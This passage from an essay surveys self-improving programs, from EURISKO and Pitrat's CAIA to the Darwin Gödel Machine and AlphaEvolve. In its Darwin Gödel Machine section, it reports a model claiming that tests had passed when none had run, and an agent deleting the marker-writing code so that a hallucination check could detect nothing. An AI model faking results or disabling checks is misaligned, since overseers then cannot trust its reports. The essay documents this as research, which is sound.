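Other researchers could not easily do the missing experiments, because Lenat kept EURISKO's source code private and later said that he had no copy of either program. Both turned up after his death in 2023. The programmer White_Flame describes the discovery in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. Lenat had joked in his thesis that anyone who wanted to steal AM should take four files, which he named. White_Flame searched for those names in November 2023 and found AM, EURISKO and some Traveller files in an archive from Stanford's AI laboratory. A password had protected the files while Lenat was alive.

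Another programmer has since run EURISKO on a current version of Interlisp, the dialect of Lisp that Lenat used, "with almost no changes". This shows that the surviving code works, but not that it can repeat Lenat's results. The archive contains files from his time at Stanford, while the Traveller runs used Xerox computers, so the recovered version may not be the one that won the tournaments. A rerun would also lack Lenat's reviews. That could be useful, because it would show how many of EURISKO's new heuristics are good when nobody deletes the bad ones.

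## How did Pitrat's CAIA write its own program, and how far did it get?

Pitrat admired EURISKO but complained in *Artificial Beings* that he couldn't examine its programs or experiment on it. He took most of his examples from his own systems, because he knew exactly how they worked. Lenat had started with a program that made discoveries and then tried to get it to improve its heuristics, while Pitrat started with a humbler job, the programming itself. According to Sabah, Pitrat thought AI researchers were too intelligent and not lazy enough, so they did too much of the work their systems should have been doing.

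### Replacing a program with rules

A typical expert system of the early 1980s had a set of rules and an inference engine, a program that finds the rules that apply and carries them out. People could add rules without touching the rest of the system, but the engine was an ordinary program written by hand. Pitrat wanted the engine to consist of rules too. He began working on this in 1983 with his reflective system MACISTE, which he presented in 1985 in a paper whose title means "MACISTE, or how to use a computer without writing a program".

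A rule from Porcheron's thesis shows what an engine has to decide. If y is a friend of x, z is a friend of y, and z is over 20, then z is also a friend of x. This rule is declarative, meaning that it states knowledge without specifying how to use it. An engine could look up x's friends, then their friends, and then check ages. It could also start by listing everybody over 20, which would usually take much longer. In an ordinary program the programmer makes this choice, but Pitrat wanted meta-rules to make it.

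Porcheron used the same notation for the meta-rules that found connections between rules. One of them shows that the friendship rule can influence itself, so an engine that doesn't check for this might get stuck in a loop.

Pitrat moved such decisions out of the engine bit by bit. Quinqueton (2022), in *Métaconnaissance ou Apprentissage en profondeur ?*, recalls a talk in Montpellier in 1986 at which Pitrat proposed to measure his progress by a half-life, the time it took to halve the number of instructions left in a program. With a half-life of one year, for example, an engine of 8,000 instructions would shrink to 1,000 in three years. A software engineer in the audience asked how he proved that his programs were correct and would eventually stop. Pitrat replied that the asylums were full of people with bugs. (He presumably meant that human minds manage without such proofs.)

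### The starting engine

Rules can't replace an engine until something can carry them out. Pitrat therefore first wrote a small "starting engine" for a simple rule language by hand, much as a programmer bootstrapping a compiler first writes a small version of it.

The starting engine accepted fewer kinds of condition than the final one, and it carried out rules in the order in which the author had listed them. The author therefore had to do some of the engine's thinking by putting the rules in a good order. The bootstrap then went roughly like this:

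1. Write the starting engine by hand.
2. Write rules, in the simple language, for translating a richer rule language into a program.
3. Let the starting engine carry out these rules, which gives a translator for the richer language.
4. Rewrite the translation rules in the richer language, in any order, and have the translator translate them.

After the last step, the author can throw away the starting engine. If he later thinks of a better way to translate rules, he adds it to the translation rules and has the current version translate the revised rules, which produces the next version.

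Porcheron followed this procedure with MILORE, using 100 of its meta-rules to produce the starting language and the rest for the final one. He first tried it on a small expert system, which ran much faster than it had with a conventional engine. When he showed Pitrat the results, Pitrat said they were very good, but that he now had to apply MILORE to itself.

This gained only a little speed, but Porcheron could now add a rule without finding the right place for it. That made his work easier, which is the purpose of a bootstrap, although MILORE had not discovered any new knowledge.

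*L'œuvre scientifique de Jacques Pitrat (1934-2019)* (Prade and Haton, 2022) quotes Pitrat's 1996 summary of MACISTE. He wrote that as the bootstrap went on, he could give the system metaknowledge "in a more and more declarative form", and that MACISTE could observe its own behaviour to look for errors and inefficiencies. Its main goal was to improve itself, but Pitrat had also used it to define metaknowledge for a general theorem prover and a general problem solver.

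### MALICE and its three methods

Pitrat based the problem solver, MALICE, on ALICE, which Laurière had completed in 1976. ALICE accepted any problem of finding an element of a finite set that satisfies a list of constraints. In Sudoku, the set contains all the ways to fill the grid, and the constraints are the printed digits and the rule against repeats. Pitrat also gives the example of choosing a meal for guests, where the constraints include what they like, what is in the fridge and how much money there is.

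Quinqueton describes three ways MALICE can solve a problem. It can reason its way to a solution with very few guesses, much as a person would. It can write a program that searches through combinations, then compile and run it. Or it can do both, reasoning until only guesswork is left and then writing a program for the rest. On a hard Sudoku, it would fill in the digits it could deduce, then write a program to search the remaining cells.

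MALICE became the solver inside CAIA, whose name is short for the French for "artificial researcher in artificial intelligence". CAIA's MONITOR agent monitors MALICE, and its MANAGER agent chooses tasks. MANAGER has by far the longest description of duties in Pitrat's 2008 report. It invents new problems, runs experiments, tries different methods on difficult problems and searches the results for anomalies. If MALICE fails to find an elegant solution, MANAGER tries to explain why. MANAGER also generates the knowledge that MALICE uses, which is the closest CAIA comes to rules writing rules.

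### A puzzle about a box

The 2008 report compares the results of one of CAIA's long runs with those of human AI scientists. Pitrat published another comparison on his blog in 2019, and it is small enough to check by hand. The puzzle, attributed to the writer Antoine de Saint-Exupéry, concerns a box built from small cubes. It asks for positive whole numbers A, B and C and a prime number P such that

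A × B = 311,850 × P and A² + B² = C².

CAIA first looked for symmetries, which are swaps of unknowns that leave the constraints unchanged. It treated this search as another problem to solve by its usual method. It found that A and B can swap places, so it added the constraint B ≤ A to avoid finding every solution twice.

It then deduced that A and B can't both be odd, which leaves three cases. If both are even, A × B is a multiple of 4. Since 311,850 is not, P must be even, and the only even prime is 2. If only A is even, B² and C² are odd squares, which always leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 8. Their difference, A², is therefore a multiple of 8, so A is a multiple of 4 and P is again 2. The same argument works if only B is even.

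So A × B = 623,700 in every case. CAIA tried the 90 pairs of numbers that fit and found two solutions, 825 × 756 with C = 1,119 and 1,155 × 540 with C = 1,275. It then kept only the deductions needed for the solution. Its explanation goes from constraint 4 straight to constraint 22, so it discarded the 17 in between.

The human proof that Pitrat compared with this one introduces three extra unknowns and needs no backtracking. It is shorter, but Pitrat thought CAIA's was clearer. (As Quinqueton retells it, the human proof also assumes that two numbers without a common factor can't both be odd. The numbers 3 and 5 show that they can, although swapping A and B repairs the argument.)

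Pitrat was judging his own system, but CAIA's proof is easy to follow if the reader is willing to take the 90 checks on trust. Quinqueton observes that people readily invent new objects to help with a proof. Adding the three extra unknowns is the most inventive step in either solution, and CAIA did nothing like it. CAIA's search for symmetries is more relevant to Pitrat's project, because CAIA turned a question about a problem into a problem it could solve.

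### A month without Pitrat

Pitrat called CAIA's long runs "lives". Each lasted more than three million seconds, or about five weeks, and he neither stepped in nor looked at what was happening. CAIA created methods for solving problems and tried them out. It also made up new problems and decided whether they were interesting enough to keep. It ranked the waiting tasks and began with the most important and easiest. There were always some bugs, but none ever stopped CAIA, and it could break out of a loop if a bug caused one.

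Pitrat then ended the run, studied it, changed the system and started another. CAIA could find which instructions were wrong and analyse its experiments, but Pitrat still had to correct the instructions and interpret the analyses.

These were probably the harder halves of both jobs. Because CAIA's instructions came from rules, a faulty instruction was often only a symptom of a fault in those rules, like the Sudoku solver's faulty rule for row 4. Similarly, in an experiment, a program can easily count how many problems each of two methods solved, but working out why one did better and what to change is much harder.

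Pitrat wrote that CAIA could have run for longer, but a month-long run already gave him more than enough improvements to make. So the speed of the bootstrap seems to have depended mostly on how fast he could work.

By the time *Artificial Beings* appeared in 2009, CAIA had gone through about 1,500 versions since 1985, or about one every six days, so many of the changes must have been small. Pitrat had begun to give CAIA arithmetic problems as well as constraint problems. As CAIA improved, he tried to hand over more of his own activities to it, which left him more time for those it couldn't yet do. He hoped that the system would eventually need no human help, but wrote that "we are very far from that state".

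### Half a million lines of C

In February 2016 Pitrat gave a copy of CAIA to Basile Starynkevitch, a software engineer who had attended his team's meetings in the 1980s and 1990s. In *From CAIA to RefPerSys* (2020), Starynkevitch counted 506,160 lines of C code, all of which CAIA had generated from rules and meta-rules. By Pitrat's account, CAIA used only two programs that it had not written, the Linux operating system and the gcc compiler.

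Starynkevitch ran a tool that estimates the cost of software from its length, and it valued CAIA at 138 years of work and nearly 19 million dollars. The formula is meant for lines written by people, so it is a poor measure of a program that generates them. Counting generated rules in the same way would make our Sudoku rule-writing rule look 27 times as impressive. Starynkevitch warns that a programmer may improve a program by replacing ten thousand lines with one thousand better ones.

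Compilers such as gcc also translate themselves, but gcc needs a programmer to specify the steps, whereas Pitrat could give CAIA separate pieces of knowledge and leave it to work them out. This may have helped him cope with the limits of his working memory. Starynkevitch points out that generated code, unlike code that people write, needn't have tidy modules. Pitrat could work on the rules and ignore the generated C code, although he still had to understand how the rules affected each other.

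CAIA also relied on gcc and the Linux kernel. The versions Starynkevitch lists have more than 21 million lines between them. He found that compiling CAIA used about 80% of gcc's optimisation passes, and guessed that CAIA would run perhaps 30% slower without them. Pitrat had told him that he didn't depend much on gcc because CAIA used only a small part of C. Starynkevitch also found a mistake in one of the generated files, and considered it a design error that CAIA never obtained more memory from the operating system as it ran.

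Prade and Haton, colleagues of Pitrat's, thought CAIA was closer to a super-ALICE than to a human brain. That seems fair, because CAIA worked mainly on constraint problems, where a program can easily check whether an answer is right, and AI research has few tests like that. Still, one person kept a system of this size developing for thirty years while it generated all its own code, so the method was clearly workable.

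It is harder to tell how much CAIA helped. Laurière had written ALICE without a bootstrap, and we can't compare CAIA with what Pitrat would have produced by programming by hand for the same thirty years. CAIA therefore gives little support to the claim that people can't build such systems alone. It also didn't complete the bootstrap. Pitrat wrote in an October 2015 blog post, quoted by Baron and Grandbastien, that a lot of work remained and that he didn't have another 55 years to finish it. He hoped other researchers would continue this "extremely difficult" task.

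### Why few people took it up

Pitrat supervised 70 theses, but CAIA was his own project. He thought an accurate description of a large system would take thousands of pages. A book could give only a general idea of its methods, and would leave out details that were often essential to the system's performance.

Starynkevitch put a copy of the code online, but it is of limited help. He quotes a definition of source code as the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify a program. By that definition, CAIA's half a million lines of C are not really its source code, because Pitrat made his changes in the rules. A newcomer would have to learn the rules and how they interact without help from the person who wrote them.

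Starynkevitch reports Pitrat's complaint that academic careers gave researchers too little incentive to build AI systems of realistic size instead of small demonstrations. A system that changes over many years is also difficult to evaluate and to write papers about. Pitrat thought conferences made this worse by judging papers conjunctively, requiring them to be good in every respect. He preferred a disjunctive standard, under which being very good in one respect could be enough. Conferences using that standard might have accepted a paper about CAIA, but they might also have accepted many bad papers with one striking idea.

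The rest of the field was also moving away from him. Prade and Haton write that from the 1980s much AI research specialised in narrower technical subjects and new formal frameworks, while Pitrat kept turning his ideas directly into programs. Neural networks later came to dominate AI. Quinqueton suspects that their dominance is a temporary effect of the demand for immediate results. That demand may be part of the reason, but neural networks were also producing results that CAIA couldn't match, so young researchers had good reasons to choose them.

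The electricity company EDF helped pay for a seminar and for the team's annual meeting on Berder, where Pitrat reported on the year's progress and complained about how hard the work was. Dormoy calls the sums modest. Pitrat didn't need much money, because he had a permanent research post until he retired in 2000 and CAIA ran on an ordinary PC. The shortage of funding for long projects mattered more for anyone who might have followed him, who would have needed a salary for many years before they had much to show.

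### RefPerSys

Starynkevitch tried to build a successor to CAIA, called RefPerSys (Reflexive Persistent System). It is free software, and he planned to bootstrap it too, with each new feature helping to build the next version. Unlike Pitrat, he thought it was futile to try to get rid of other people's software, and he wanted to give RefPerSys declarative knowledge about how to use such software, including machine-learning libraries.

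In March 2020, five months after Pitrat's death, Starynkevitch described RefPerSys as early work in progress. He had designed a way to represent objects and save them between runs, and was working on a graphical interface. He had not yet built the parts that had made CAIA interesting, which were the agenda for managing the system's tasks and the rules and meta-rules compiled into code. Two people in India had contributed, and he was asking for more volunteers, funding, old hardware and books. In 2022 Baron and Grandbastien still described RefPerSys by its aims, which included applying it beyond constraint problems, in areas such as health.

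## Can learning and automated search do what people cannot write by hand?

Lenat and Pitrat began by writing down a great deal of knowledge for their programs. An older idea was to write as little as possible and have the machine learn the rest. Turing (1950) came to this idea by estimating how much work it would take to write everything by hand. He guessed that a program able to pass for a person in conversation would need no more than a billion binary digits. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so at that rate sixty people could finish the job in fifty years if they never had to throw anything away. He wrote that a faster method "seems desirable".

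### Turing's child machine

Turing's faster method was to program a child's mind and then teach it. He did not expect the first child machine to be good, so an experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, and then try a different design. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be quicker because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to correct it, instead of relying on random mutations.

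Teaching by reward and punishment alone would be slow, because each reward or punishment carries so little information. Turing pointed out that a child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. He therefore also wanted to give the machine instructions in a symbolic language. Some would be about which rule of logic to apply next, such as an instruction not to use a method that has proved slower than another. These are meta-rules, and like most of Davis's they affect how well a machine reasons without making its reasoning invalid. Turing thought the machine might produce some of them itself by generalising from experience. He did not explain how, but the idea of a program that writes its own meta-rules is at least as old as his paper.

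He also dealt with an apparent paradox. A machine's rules are supposed to determine what it does in every situation, so how can they change? Turing answered that the rules that change are less ambitious ones, which claim to hold only for a while, and he suggested a comparison with the Constitution of the United States. Congress passes and repeals laws under a constitution that stays the same. Similarly, Samuel's checkers program kept changing its weights but never its procedure for changing them. (The Constitution also contains rules for amending itself, so the comparison works for reflective systems too.)

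The disadvantage is that the teacher will often be "very largely ignorant" of what is going on inside the machine, whereas Pitrat could at least read his own rules.

### Sutton and Clune

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of programs that learn from rewards, argued that the main lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods that can use a lot of computation beat the others by a large margin. He attributed this to the falling price of computation. If researchers assume their computers will stay the same, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But much more computation becomes available soon after a typical project ends, and the methods that can use it do better.

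One of Sutton's examples is the computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 using deep search. He recalls that most computer chess researchers were dismayed because they had tried to use human understanding of the game. Chess programs disappointed McCarthy for a similar reason.

Sutton's argument is about which methods have worked best, and it doesn't show that people were unable to write the better program by hand. Jeff Clune came closer to Pitrat's doubt in *AI-GAs* (2019). He described most AI research as the first half of an unstated plan, in which researchers invent the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and somebody eventually has to put them together.

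Clune lists nearly sixty possible building blocks and calls the list very partial. A version of one part may work well with some parts and badly with others. Many parts would also be learned systems that are hard to interpret, so when the machine failed, its designers would struggle to tell which part to change. The successful attempts he mentions combined only about six to thirteen parts. He also thinks the job might take a large team years or decades, while science mostly rewards small teams for publishing a few papers a year. Pitrat, who tried to do the job alone, had made much the same complaint.

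Clune proposed that people should instead write an algorithm that generates the AI. It would have to learn the structure of the AI's neural network, how the network learns, and the problems it learns from. He thought the last was the hardest. As evidence for his approach, he cited the history of computer vision. Researchers first tried to program it by hand, then designed features such as edge detectors and had a program learn how to use them. From about 2012 they had programs learn the features too, which worked better. Like Chalmers, he also cited evolution, but he noted that it had used an enormous amount of computation and that nobody knew how to get the same result with much less. Clune thought his approach was more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first, but said he was highly uncertain.

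### What language models settle

Large language models are the most impressive success of Turing's approach so far. Each model contains billions of numbers, which training adjusts until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection. People write the training procedure and choose the text, but they don't write rules for the tasks the model can then do, such as summarising a contract or finding a bug. Nobody knows how to write rules that would do those tasks nearly as well.

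So people can build a system with abilities they could not specify. This weakens Dormoy's comparison between solving a problem and programming a solver, because the designers no longer have to explain the method. It also counts against a strong version of Pitrat's doubt, because people built the early large language models, which were fairly intelligent, mostly with ordinary software and did not need an intelligent program to help them.

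The success of large language models doesn't settle whether people can build a system that designs better systems. People still did much of what Clune wanted an algorithm to do, including designing the transformer, the type of network behind most of these models. The models also learned from text written by millions of people, so they drew on a great deal of human intelligence, though little of it was their designers' own. AlphaGo Zero could surpass human play because the rules of Go determine who has won. Learning to predict what people write offers no similar way to surpass them. Developers therefore also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, but somebody has to supply the check.

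### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had language models do some of the designing. They kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites its own code, but replaced his proofs with tests. The program improves a language-model agent, which is a language model plus the tools, instructions and code that let it carry out tasks. It changes only the code around the model.

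The first agent was deliberately simple. It could run commands, and it could view files or replace them, but it had no way to change a single line without rewriting the whole file. From there the program repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents, which at first contains only the starting agent.
2. Have another language model, OpenAI's o1, read the record of a task that the parent failed and propose one general improvement.
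3. Have the parent make this improvement to its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test the child on 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, test it on 50 more, and give the most promising agents a longer test.
5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The program usually prefers parents with high scores, but also those it has not used much. The chance of choosing an agent is proportional to

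1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the agent's score as a fraction and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The program is therefore nearly three times as likely to choose an agent that scores 40% and has no working children as one that scores 50% and already has four.

Zhang and colleagues ran the method for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench contains real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot contains shorter exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions with parts removed.

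| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Best agent from the full method | 50% | 38% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39% | 28% |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23% | 14% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |

The archive mattered most. It let the program go back to an earlier agent or keep working on one that looked disappointing. Without it, one bad change made all the later ones harder, and the program made almost no progress. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents, so a program that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

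The third row bears most directly on recursive self-improvement, because the starting agent does all the editing. The agents can get better at programming tasks, but the editor never improves. The SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full method, so most of the gain didn't depend on agents becoming better at changing agents. The remaining 11 points may have, but the comparison is not quite fair, because the full run cost about $22,000 and this one about $10,000. More money might not have helped this version much, since Zhang and colleagues report that its gains quickly tapered off.

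The share of children that could still edit code is more direct evidence that the editors improved. It was 51% in the full SWE-bench run, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made all the changes. Even so, about half of the changes in the full run destroyed the ability to make further changes, like the tidying rule that deleted the Sudoku solver's rule-writing rule. The program could continue after such a change because the parent was still in the archive.

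The changes were sensible and fairly ordinary. Agents could now view part of a file and replace a particular piece of text. They made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best, and they tried again if their solution changed only the tests. The best agent did about as well as OpenHands, a human-designed agent that scored 51% on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks. The program took about two weeks to reach that level.

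### How much of the improvement was real?

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7%, down from 38% on the sample, while the starting agent scored 14.2%, about the same as on the sample. The best agent's higher score on the sample was probably due partly to luck, but its improvement over the starting agent is still large.

Answers could also have leaked into the program's code, because o1 had access to the benchmark's private tests when it proposed improvements. Zhang and colleagues checked the records and the modified code and found no sign of this. They also tested the best agent from each benchmark on the other one. The SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, so its improvements were not just answers to SWE-bench problems. The Polyglot agent gained less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% against the starting agent's 20%.

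The improvements would be of lasting use only if they also worked with other language models. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the SWE-bench agents, the starting agent scored 19% and the best one 59.5%. The best Polyglot agent, which had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, beat the starting agent by only about one point when tested with two Claude models. Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the second looks more like evidence that some of them compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini.

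In a separate experiment, one agent did game a test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text without running anything. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. To detect this, Zhang and colleagues had the agent's code add special markers to the record whenever it really used a tool. Markers in the model's own text meant that it was imitating a tool instead of using one. The researchers then ran the program with a score that rewarded agents for no longer imitating tools.

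One agent got a perfect score after only two changes. It had removed the code that wrote the markers the check relied on, although its instructions prohibited changing them, so the check had nothing left to detect. EURISKO's H59 had tampered with its records in much the same way. Another agent made progress without gaming the check but scored lower. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents, and found that gaming was more common when the code was visible. But hiding it wasn't enough, because the agents' own code produced the markers.

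### AlphaEvolve

The Darwin Gödel Machine improves the agent that makes the changes, while AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary coding agent (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025), usually improves a program for some other job. The user describes the problem and provides a starting program and an evaluator, a program that scores proposed solutions. Google's Gemini language models suggest changes to some of the better programs found so far, the evaluator scores the results, and the best go into a database for the next round. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that the search tries to keep a variety of programs, for example of different lengths.

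Some of AlphaEvolve's first tasks were part of building AI. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications in code used to train Gemini, which made that code 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Because AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models, it helped speed up the production of its own successors.

The effect was small, though. If making the code 23% faster cut training time by 1%, the code must have accounted for only about 5% of that time. Even if AlphaEvolve had made it infinitely fast, training would have taken about 95% as long. Running the same training faster also produces the same model, so to get a better one, Google would have to use the time it saved, perhaps by training for longer.

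AlphaEvolve also found a rule for scheduling work in Google's data centres that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, and it removed unnecessary parts from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips. Google DeepMind notes that the scheduling rule is readable code, which makes it easier to check and correct. People can often read what automated search produces, which can give it an advantage over Turing's child machine.

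When researchers tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in 20%. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The usual method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. The system also helped find better rules for deciding what to remove from a computer's fast memory. This took two days, when it had previously taken people months. These are a company's claims about its own product, but they suggest the first results were not a fluke.

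*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) takes on a harder matrix problem. The usual way to multiply two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps. Strassen's method takes about n^2.81, and mathematicians want to know how low the exponent can go. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries. AlphaEvolve rewrote the researchers' program, which searched for a proof of a tighter upper bound on the exponent. Each version ran for about five hours on one graphics processor, starting from the best solution found by the version it was based on.

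A search like this might exploit small rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic that make the limit look lower than it is. The researchers therefore recalculated the final result with exact fractions, replacing each logarithm with a fraction chosen so that any error could only raise the calculated limit. Readers can accept the result without trusting or understanding the code that AlphaEvolve wrote.

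### What people still supplied

| | Darwin Gödel Machine | AlphaEvolve on Gemini's training | AlphaEvolve on the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Existing models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Gemini models | Gemini models |
| Goal | Solve more programming tasks | Make one piece of code faster | Prove a lower limit |
| Test | Two existing benchmarks | Automatic measurement | The limit that each program finds, plus an exact check at the end |
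| Outer loop | A fixed archive and rule for choosing parents | A fixed evolutionary search | A fixed evolutionary search |

In the exponent project, people also supplied the mathematical theory that turns a solution into a proof. The fixed outer loop corresponds to the constitution in Turing's comparison.

Zhang and colleagues note that the outer loop of the Darwin Gödel Machine is also code, so an agent could in principle edit it. They left it fixed because testing such changes could take far more computation. Later researchers have changed it. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure of an agent together with all its descendants, a group called a clade. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions Hyperagents, a system in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified.

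### Where automated search works

In *pAI/MSc*, Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026) name three conditions behind many recent successes: a bounded domain, quick evaluation and an automatic objective. Their example is AutoResearch, which runs machine-learning experiments. It edits a single file, each experiment lasts at most five minutes, and a program measures how well the resulting model predicts text.

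EURISKO's work on the Traveller game met all three conditions more than forty years ago. The biggest change since then has been in the quality of the suggestions. Lenat's programs could make useful changes only to very short pieces of code. A language model has learned from a great deal of working code and can often change a long program without breaking it.

Tests don't have to be very fast, but the slower they are, the more a search depends on good suggestions. In two weeks of running experiments one after another, AutoResearch could do about 4,000, while the exponent project could test only 67 programs on one processor. The Darwin Gödel Machine got its SWE-bench results from just 80 children, too few attempts for random changes to the code to have any hope of working.

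Abdelmoneum and colleagues argue that academic research, and theory in particular, meets none of the three conditions. There is no fixed set of things to try. Other scientists may take years to notice that a result matters. No automatic score captures whether work is new, correct and valuable in the long run, and the existing measures are easy to game. Some research systems use a language model to review their papers, but someone then has to check whether its reviews are any good.

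Their own system is less ambitious. A person provides a hypothesis, and 23 specialised agents try to turn it into a paper with at most ten further interventions. The system can reject an incomplete draft but can't certify that a complete one is true. Earlier versions often kept working long after the results were good enough, and sometimes made them worse, because it is hard to write a test for when to stop.

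### Is writing the test the old difficulty again?

A test can be much easier to write than a program that passes it. Suppose someone wants a program that solves Sudokus, and scores each answer by counting how many of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contain no repeated digit. A correct grid scores 27, but so does an empty one, and an automated search would probably find the empty one first because it takes no work to produce.

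The person could also require every cell to contain a digit, but the program could still get full marks by printing the same completed grid for every puzzle. Requiring the answer to keep the digits printed in the puzzle closes the last loophole. The test then has only three conditions and would work equally well for a solving method that nobody has thought of yet, which removes much of the difficulty for Sudoku.

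Still, a test has to work in cases that its author hasn't seen, just as a rule-writing rule does. A mistake in the test can also be harder to notice, because people use the score to judge whether things are going well. A more powerful search is better at finding loopholes, so a test that worked well with an older model may fail with a newer one.

Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* tells AlphaEvolve's users to express their aim as a single score that rises as solutions improve. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* warns that the search works less well if the score sometimes falls when a solution gets better. A consistent score is easy to define if the aim is speed. If nobody can measure the aim directly, users may have to build a model that estimates it, tune the model on real observations and check it on others, which gives them a second difficult program to get right.

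Experts can take a long time to work out what they want. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery, found that to do this, experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the rewards that would guide the system to valid solutions. Many details became clear only after they had seen some results. Pitrat worked on CAIA in a similar way.

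The experts did have an advantage over Pitrat, because they could correct one evaluator instead of a large collection of interacting rules. They also had a fairly clear idea of what counted as a valid solution in mathematics. There is no exact definition or quick measurement of a better designer of AI systems, so anyone who wants one has to use a substitute. Zhang and colleagues used programming benchmarks, assuming that an agent that is better at programming will also be better at improving its own code. That is reasonable for editing the code. But o1, which stayed the same throughout, decided what to improve, so the program never got better at choosing what to change.

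## Does accumulated metaknowledge make the next improvement easier?

Pitrat hoped that each version of a bootstrap would make the next one easier to produce by adding to the knowledge available for the work. In *Artificial Beings*, he writes that this could show up as larger improvements from one version to the next or as less need for human help.

Suppose version 10 of a program solves 50 problems from a fixed collection, and its author spends 40 hours producing version 11, which solves 55. If the next 40 hours add more than five problems, or the next five problems take less than 40 hours, the bootstrap may be working, or the author may simply have become a better programmer. If progress slows down, the remaining problems may just be harder. A fairer test would compare the same work with and without the accumulated knowledge.

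CAIA's 1,500 or so versions aren't enough to pass this test, because we don't know how large each step was. Pitrat wrote that CAIA could do more and more tasks at least as well as he could, which is some evidence that it needed less help. The size of a rule base is weaker evidence, because anyone can keep adding rules, even if each one takes longer than the last to fit in with the others.

### Engelbart's three activities

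Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who invented the computer mouse, had a similar plan for groups of people. He wanted researchers who built tools for thinking to use them in their own work, so that each tool would help them build the next. In the 1960s, researchers at his California laboratory wrote their reports and programs with the software they were developing.

Engelbart later divided an organisation's work into three activities. For a car maker, activity A is making cars. Activity B is improving how it makes cars, perhaps by redesigning an assembly line. Activity C is improving how it makes improvements, perhaps by having its factories share what they learn from each redesign.

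Suppose activity B adds 10 cars a day to a factory's output every year. After ten years, the factory makes 100 more cars a day. If activity C makes each year's gain 10% larger than the last, the factory makes 159 more instead. But people working on C have less time for B, so C is worthwhile only if the gains grow enough to make up for the lost time.

Pitrat's bootstrap needs something like activity C. A program could collect a lot of knowledge that helps it solve more problems without its next improvement becoming any easier.

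### Lenat starts again with common sense

Lenat thought EURISKO had failed to keep improving partly because it had too little knowledge. People usually learn something new by connecting it to something they already know, so a program with very little knowledge can't learn much. For example, a program can't draw an analogy with water flowing through a pipe if it has no knowledge of water or pipes.

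In 1984 he therefore began Cyc, a project to write down the everyday knowledge that people take for granted, such as the fact that a glass must be upright to hold water. He expected people to enter the first part by hand. Cyc would then have enough knowledge to learn by reading, with people answering its questions, and would eventually do its own research. In Pitrat's terms, human help would stay high for years and then fall.

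By the time Lenat died in 2023, Cyc contained millions of assertions, and companies and government agencies had used it. But people were still entering knowledge by hand, and Cyc had not become the independent researcher Lenat had planned. One could explain this by saying that Cyc still knew too little, but the same explanation could be given however large Cyc became.

Language models have since picked up a great deal of everyday knowledge from text, without anyone first writing some of it for them as rules. This counts against Lenat's view that a program has to start with hand-written knowledge, though he may still have been right that knowing more makes learning easier. A direct test would be to give EURISKO the contents of Cyc and see whether it found good heuristics about mathematics more often than once every 45 hours.

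### Half the rules every year

XCON, an expert system that configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), shows how expensive a large stock of rules can be. DEC let customers choose from so many components that most of the systems it sold were unique, and somebody had to work out how the parts of each one fitted together.

Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. That is around 60 rules a week. XCON produced satisfactory results but was becoming harder to change.

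Suppose a team can write or revise 3,100 rules a year, and half of existing rules need revision every year. When the program has 2,000 rules, the team revises 1,000 of them and has time to add 2,100 new ones. When it has 6,200 rules, the team spends the whole year revising 3,100 of them and can't add any.

Some of this revision was needed because DEC kept changing its products, and a rule about an obsolete disk drive needs replacing however small the program is. The growing difficulty of making changes is more worrying for Pitrat, because the same step takes more human help than before.

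DEC responded with a new rule language, RIME, and began to rewrite XCON in it. XCON's developers had habits for deciding how a new rule should work with the old ones, but much of this knowledge was only implicit in the rules. RIME made some of it explicit by requiring developers to assign each rule to a part of the problem and give it a particular job there, such as proposing a next step, ruling one out or carrying one out.

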